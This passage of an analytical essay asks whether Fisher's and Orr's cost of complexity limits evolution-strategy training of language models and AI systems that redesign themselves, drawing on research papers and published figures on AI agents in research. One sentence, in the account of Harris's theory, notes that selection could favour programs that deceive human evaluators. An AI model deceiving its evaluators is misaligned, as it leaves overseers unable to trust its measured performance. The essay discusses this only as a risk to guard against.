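These models had already learned a lot from text. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. To make this practical, they built each random change from small matrices, which made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster. Their model reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventionally trained one. The two models had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needed large populations,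 whereas Qiu and colleagues improved a trained model with only 30 candidates.

### Progress when every candidate is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, show that evolution strategies can keep improving a trained model even when almost none of the random changes they try improves it. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 generations, with 30 candidates per generation. At first, a significant fraction of the candidates beat the current model. Partway through, this fraction fell to about zero, but the model kept improving. The same thing happened in a network with 60,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

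Averaging can produce this result on Fisher's sphere. All the random changes have almost the same length, so sideways movement lowers their scores by almost the same amount, but the scores still differ according to how far each change moved in a useful direction. In these experiments, the combined step was about one-eleventh as long as a single candidate's change, so if harm grows with the square of the length, the step did less than a hundredth of the harm.

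Smaller changes produced more candidates that beat the current model, but progress was much slower because noise obscured the differences between the candidates. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 changes, shortened to the length of a normal combined step. This improved the model, but less than averaging did.

Averaging doesn't explain how so few trials are enough. With seven billion parameters and 30 candidates, their formula implies that each combined step moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as in the useful direction. The scores also contain too little information to locate an optimum among billions of equally important variables. A run of 500 generations produces 15,000 scores. If each score is the number of correct answers to 800 problems, it provides less than 10 bits, so the whole run provides under 150,000 bits. By the counting argument, halving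 the distance to the optimum in seven billion dimensions would take at least seven billion bits.

### Evidence for a low effective dimensionality

The likely explanation is that most directions hardly affect the score. In terms of unequal traits, nearly all the λs would be close to zero, and sideways movement along those axes would be harmless. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a few combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them. Qiu and colleagues suggested that this might be why their small populations worked, but didn't test it.

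In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) cite two more recent results. Qiyao Liang and colleagues found that a few directions dominate the improvements in score. John Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

Gan and Isola's own experiments are hard to reconcile with treating every parameter as a trait. They added random noise of the same size per parameter to models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and a larger share of the changes improved the scores of larger models. If every parameter were an equally important trait, x would be 64 times as large in a model with 64 times as many parameters at the same distance from the optimum. A 46 per cent chance of improvement in the smallest model would then fall to less than one in a billion in the largest.

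They also tested a method without successive steps. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the original model, keeps the 50 best resulting models and combines their answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or outperformed reinforcement learning. Part of the gain came from voting, which also improved models trained in other ways. In a test on school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from correcting the format of answers and 12.3 points from solving problems the original model had got wrong. Correcting the format may require progress in very few directions.

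The method failed on untrained models and did little for very small ones, so a low effective dimensionality can't be a property of large networks in general. Earlier training seems to create it, or to place the model where many directions lead to improvement. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) calls it an open question why helpful changes are so abundant. It tested 300 changes at several noise levels in each of 18 models and found changes that improved mathematics scores in 12 of them.

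A direction that doesn't affect one score can still affect another. Gan and Isola found that the changes that most improved one task tended to harm others. This is pleiotropy in Fisher's sense, except that the strategy selects on only one of the tasks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies alter far more parameters than GRPO, move the model much farther from its starting point and can erase earlier abilities. But Qiu and colleagues found that a model trained to give short answers changed its behaviour less under an evolution strategy than under GRPO. They measured this on questions like those used in training, so the model could still have lost abilities that the questions didn't test.

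## Whether the cost applies to systems that improve their own designs

Evolution strategies adjust a language model's parameters, but someone still has to choose its architecture, training data and training method. AI systems now do a growing share of that design work. If Orr's result applies to these systems, each generation of AI should be harder to improve than the one before, because a more complex design has more features that a change can disrupt.

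In the simplest version of the argument, a system has many features that all have to work, and a change has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking each one. With 100 features, about 90 per cent of changes break nothing. That falls to 37 per cent with 1,000 features and to fewer than one in 20,000 with 10,000. Fisher's geometry makes the argument stronger, because a change can do harm without breaking anything. For example, new training data might make a model much better at chemistry but very slightly worse at a thousand other things, and the small losses could outweigh the gain.

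### Earlier arguments that complexity slows progress

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in 2011, in reply to Ray Kurzweil's prediction that progress would keep accelerating. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", which is that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because the closer they look, the more variation they find. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software has to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought scientists were unlikely to have the necessary understanding by 2045.

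Allen and Greaves meant the complexity of what scientists are trying to understand, not the number of features a change might disturb. In Fisher's model, their complexity brake would make it harder for a designer to tell which way the optimum lies. Engineers have since built very capable AI without first explaining the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience was less of an obstacle than Allen and Greaves implied.

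Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that progress gets harder as AI improves, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. In an earlier essay, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This assumption is about the difficulty of the whole task, so it could be true even if no change had harmful side effects.

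*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a similar position, the "intelligence fizzle", without endorsing it. On this view, most search spaces are exponentially vast, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself might gain only log(w). Reinvesting the gain then achieves almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second 6.915, and later rounds hardly more. Fisher's cost is much milder. The volume of trait space also grows exponentially with the number of traits n, but on a single smooth peak a blind search can continue from each improvement it finds. Halving the distance to the optimum therefore takes a number of trials proportional to n.

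### How well a designer has to aim

Fisher's mutations are blind, whereas an engineer usually has a reason for proposing a change. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the proposed change and the straight line to the optimum. A change aimed directly at the optimum has c = 1, and one at right angles to that line has c = 0. By Fisher's condition for improvement, a step of length r helps whenever r is below 2zc. The best step has length r = zc and leaves a distance of

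z√(1 − c²).

For a machine, "fitness" can be whatever measure of quality the developer uses. If this measure follows the usual bell-shaped curve, the log-fitness deficit is z²/2, and a step of the best length removes a fraction c² of it. A proposal with c = 0.5 can therefore remove at most a quarter of the deficit, whatever its length.

For blind proposals, the average of c² is exactly 1/n, because the squares of a direction's cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1 and a blind direction favours no axis. The table gives the number of steps it takes to halve the distance if every step has the same c and the best length. The last column gives the number of traits at which blind proposals would typically be this well aimed.

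| Cosine (c) | Distance removed per step | Steps to halve the distance | Equivalent number of traits for blind proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 13,900 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 138 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 1 | 1.2 |

The simple evolution strategy, which is a real blind search, needs about 340 trials with 100 variables rather than 138, because it has no advance information about which proposals point the right way or how long to make them.

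The number of traits, n, affects these results only through c. If c² falls as 1/n, Fisher's cost of complexity applies in full. If a developer can keep c at 0.5 while the system grows from 100 traits to 10,000, halving the distance to the optimum takes five steps at either size.

Keeping c constant is hard, though. Suppose the developer knows exactly what is wrong with some of the traits and changes only those. Then c² is the share of the deficit that those traits account for. A developer who can diagnose a quarter of the deficit has c = 0.5, whether the system has 100 traits or a million. Once the developer fixes those traits, the remaining deficit lies entirely in undiagnosed traits, and c drops to zero until somebody learns more. The developer's understanding therefore has to grow as the design improves, which is where Allen and Greaves's brake would matter.

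The extra aim also has to come from information other than the trial results. A search guided only by whether each new version is better than the old one needs a number of trials proportional to n, by the counting argument in the previous section. A developer can also use theory, error logs and other people's results. Training a neural network includes calculating the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, so the proposed changes to the parameters are far from random. Developers generally have no such calculation for choices like which data to collect or how to connect a network's parts.

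### Side effects

Good aim is not enough if every change also disturbs everything else. Suppose a developer makes a correction of length 1, aimed straight at the optimum, and the same change shifts other traits at random by a typical amount of 0.1 each. With m affected traits, the unwanted movement has a length of about 0.1√m, and

c² ≈ 1/(1 + m/100).

| Traits in the system | c² if all traits are affected | c² if 20 traits are affected |
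|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

In the middle column, a developer who knows precisely what to fix still faces the same 1/n decline as a blind search. Making the change smaller doesn't help, since it shrinks the correction and the side effects in the same proportion. Such a developer avoids the cost of complexity only if side effects stay confined as the system grows.

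Updates to a trained language model look more like the middle column, because the model's abilities share the same parameters. In Gan and Isola's experiments, the random changes that most improved one task tended to harm performance on others. Ordinary software looks more like the last column, at least when programmers have separated its parts well. A fault in the code that loads training data doesn't have to affect the code that answers users. An AI system contains both a trained model and ordinary software, so a single value of n or c is unlikely to describe all of it.

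### Finding the part that needs fixing

In Welch and Waxman's version of Fisher's model, dividing an organism into modules only partly reduced the cost of complexity, because mutations fell on the modules at random. A developer can choose which module to change. If a system has 1,000 traits in 100 modules of ten, and all the error is in one module, a blind search that keeps every improvement needs about 3,400 trials to halve the distance to the optimum. This is the same number as without modules, because only one trial in 100 changes the faulty module. A developer who knows which module is faulty needs only about 34 trials, even if the changes within it are still blind.

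If only one module is faulty and tests are reliable, a developer can find it with few tests by testing half of the modules together, then half of those that could still be faulty, and so on. This takes seven tests for 100 modules and 14 for 10,000. The part of the cost of complexity that grew in proportion to the number of modules then grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Developers do use this kind of separation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a public model design and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At the largest scale they tested, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient by 2025, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They could measure each contribution by changing one part while holding the other fixed,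 a comparison that a population of organisms can't run on itself.

However, a part that is easy to swap can still have widespread effects. For example, new data may change everything a model learns. The benefit of a new component can also depend on the rest of the system, just as the effect of a mutation can depend on other genes (epistasis), so two parts that each worked well before may work badly together.

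### Testing changes and undoing them

A developer can test a change on a copy and return to the original if the copy works worse. Populations in Orr's model lose most of their helpful mutations by chance, but a developer who recognises every improvement can keep them all. Software also need not accumulate an equivalent of a small population's drift load, because developers can usually remove harmful changes they discover later.

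Recognising improvements becomes the difficulty. Suppose two versions of a model each answer about half of a separate set of 1,000 problems correctly. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. To detect an improvement of half a percentage point at two standard errors, the developer needs 80,000 problems per version. If a system has ten times as many traits and each improvement is therefore a tenth as large, every test needs 100 times as many problems. The developer also needs ten times as many improvements, so total testing rises a thousandfold.

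This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the developer tests each change separately. Testing both versions on the same problems reduces the error, and testing many changes in combination lets the developer use each measurement to evaluate several of them. But a developer can only undo harm that somebody notices, and a change that improves the measured score may damage an ability that no test covers.

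Small experiments can also be misleading. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. In very small training runs, the LSTM needed about six times as much computation to match the Transformer. In runs with a hundred times as much computation, the ratio was 28, and the researchers extrapolated it to about 91 at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. An improvement with a smaller initial advantage could look worthless in a small experiment. Developers who discard it lose a good change, much as a population does through drift. They can prevent this by paying for larger experiments.

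### Replacing the design or moving the goal

In Orr's model, a population approaches one fixed optimum, and a change of a given size becomes less likely to help as the population gets closer. AI developers often move the optimum. A system that answers questions well may next have to write software, which puts it far from its new optimum. If the distance z doubles while the number of traits n quadruples, the scaled mutation size x = r√n/(2z) stays the same, and so does the chance that a random change of size r helps. An AI system could therefore become much more complex without improvements becoming rarer, provided that people keep giving it new tasks that it does badly.

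Systems that improve their own designs can also change the trait space. Many features of the LSTM have no counterpart in the Transformer, and vice versa, so replacing one with the other wasn't a long step along existing axes. Fisher's model can't represent such a change. The artificial networks of Le Nagard and colleagues evolved new independent traits, but through many small mutations.

Harris builds a theory around replacements of this kind. He starts with a standard biological model in which random mutations scatter a population around a bell-shaped fitness peak. In this part of the theory, the long-run growth rate falls as dimensions are added. If every offspring mutates, and the mutations in each dimension are typically a tenth as wide as the peak, Harris's formula gives a rate of 61 per cent of the maximum with ten dimensions and 0.7 per cent with 100.

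For self-designing AIs, he replaces random mutations with a tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, the successors propose their own, and no program occurs twice. Nearly all possible programs would crash or do nothing useful, so the theory depends on programs proposing successors from the tiny fraction that work. Humans control fitness, the computing power they allocate to each program's descendants.

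Long-run success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean over time of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has a geometric mean of 2. It eventually outgrows a lineage with a constant fitness of 1.9, even if it starts in a generation with a fitness of 1. A temporarily worse design can therefore be worth keeping, whereas in Orr's adaptive walks every step has to increase fitness.

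Directed design doesn't guarantee improvement, however. In Harris's example, each program can propose only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. To exclude such cases, he assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum probability of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants remain identical to it. Fitness then converges to the highest value of any reachable program. Roughly speaking, if newer designs were worse, locked copies of the better old ones would outgrow them.

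The theorem does not show how long this takes. The tree has no traits, distances or step sizes, so under Harris's assumptions improvements may or may not become rarer as programs grow. His theory shows that replacing random mutation changes the mathematics, but not whether the cost of complexity still applies. It also implies that, even with better-aimed changes, selection favours deception as well as real ability if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests of performance instead of human judgement.

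### What the history of evolution can show

Yudkowsky objects to historical comparisons mainly because they usually leave out the most important feature, the ability of an agent to redesign its own mind. Humans have invented agriculture, science and computers, but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could make all three kinds of improvement to itself, so its growth might be much faster than any that evolution or human economies have produced. He also notes that a rational agent, unlike a physical process, looks for ways around an obstacle. He recommends working out the underlying mechanisms of self-improvement instead of arguing from supposedly similar past events.

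Yudkowsky does present one piece of evolutionary evidence for an intelligence explosion. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so blind selection kept improving the brain of a very complex animal without an obvious slowdown. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, and it is weak evidence about Orr's result in particular, because nobody knows whether the number of traits under selection rose over that period or how far each species was from its optimum.

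*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post, accepts most of the differences between intelligence and evolution. Intelligence has goals, thinks ahead, runs experiments, copies solutions from others and can cross gaps where every intermediate form would be worse. But the post argues that both depend on luck when they need something new, and that each discovery may be farther from the last. In the terms used here, a designer would have a high c when applying familiar ideas and a low c when looking for unfamiliar ones. One of the post's examples was that no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. Programs have since done so, but past knowledge may still be a poor guide to the next discovery.

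A reader commenting on the post raises a separate limit, which is that circuit design and computer memory management both involve problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. The reader adds that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier than the worst ones.

### AI systems in AI research

AI systems already help build their successors, and their developers have begun to publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help.

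| Task | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increases don't measure ability alone. A completed task also isn't necessarily an improvement, since an agent can run an experiment perfectly and find that the idea doesn't work. The figures therefore don't directly estimate either c or the chance that a change to a model helps.

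People still seem to provide much of the direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed research infrastructure and monitored experiments, and high-level planning was a small part of their activity.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares real work inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks. At 80 per cent reliability, extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September could handle tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's figure for real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, 133 times lower. The 80 per cent threshold is strict, because if a fifth of real tasks were impossible as set, a perfect agent would only just reach it. Still, a gap this large is some evidence that agents do worse when a task has more connections to its surroundings.

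The effect on the pace of research is harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites researchers' estimates that AI makes them about two or four times as productive, but advises caution about both. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code using its Mythos model, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments and other kinds of labour.

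AI progress has been rapid. Developers often track it by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's results for 13 models on one fixed dataset. The logarithm of perplexity, a common way to express loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's curve, in which loss also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. In April, before most of these results, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found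 strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

### Why faster progress leaves the cost open

The rate of progress is the number of attempts multiplied by the average gain from each, and a cost of complexity affects only the gain. Suppose OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration came from running 14 times as many experiments. The average experiment would then have achieved half as much as before, which is consistent with models having become harder to improve. If the number of experiments had risen only 3.5-fold, the average experiment would have achieved twice as much as before, but the loss curve would look the same.

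The number of attempts has been growing. eWeek reports that OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but computing power had also grown so much that it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

More computing power also changes the apparent size of the gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with three times as much computation as the year before. Matching that model with the old algorithms would take 3.3 times as much computation as the new model used, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But some of them work better at larger scales, and at the previous year's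 scale they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks this bias is probably small in practice, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, before the scale has changed much.

Davidson divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If the ratio is above 1, AI systems that took over all the research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains this with an equation from economics that includes a "fishing-out" effect, in which later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. A cost of complexity could be one cause of that effect.

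The cost of complexity wouldn't necessarily stop AI progress from accelerating. Suppose the gain per attempt falls as 1/n, where n is the number of traits, and an AI four times as efficient has twice as many traits. Each attempt then achieves half as much, but the same hardware can run four times as many AI researchers. If they make four times as many attempts, progress is twice as fast. If the more efficient AI instead has 16 times as many traits, each attempt achieves a sixteenth as much and progress is a quarter as fast. Orr's formula doesn't show which case applies, because it describes how speed depends on n, not how n depends on ability.

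Other limits could hold back self-improvement even if there were no cost of complexity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises the time it takes to build and train each successor. Progress can't become infinitely fast in a finite time unless that delay shrinks towards zero. Naam estimates from current data that the feedback from AI improving AI would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Neither argument depends on how many features a change disturbs, so a slowdown would not be evidence for the cost of complexity, just as an acceleration is not evidence against it.

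To measure the cost directly, a developer would have to record how many design changes it tried, how many helped and by how much, and compare simple and complex systems given the same computing power. Much of the relevant information is confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

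A commenter in an online discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa says their team can now test more product ideas at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before. If "as often" means the same share of the ideas tested, AI has increased the number of attempts without making each one more likely to succeed. The share of good ideas has fallen if it instead means the same number per month.
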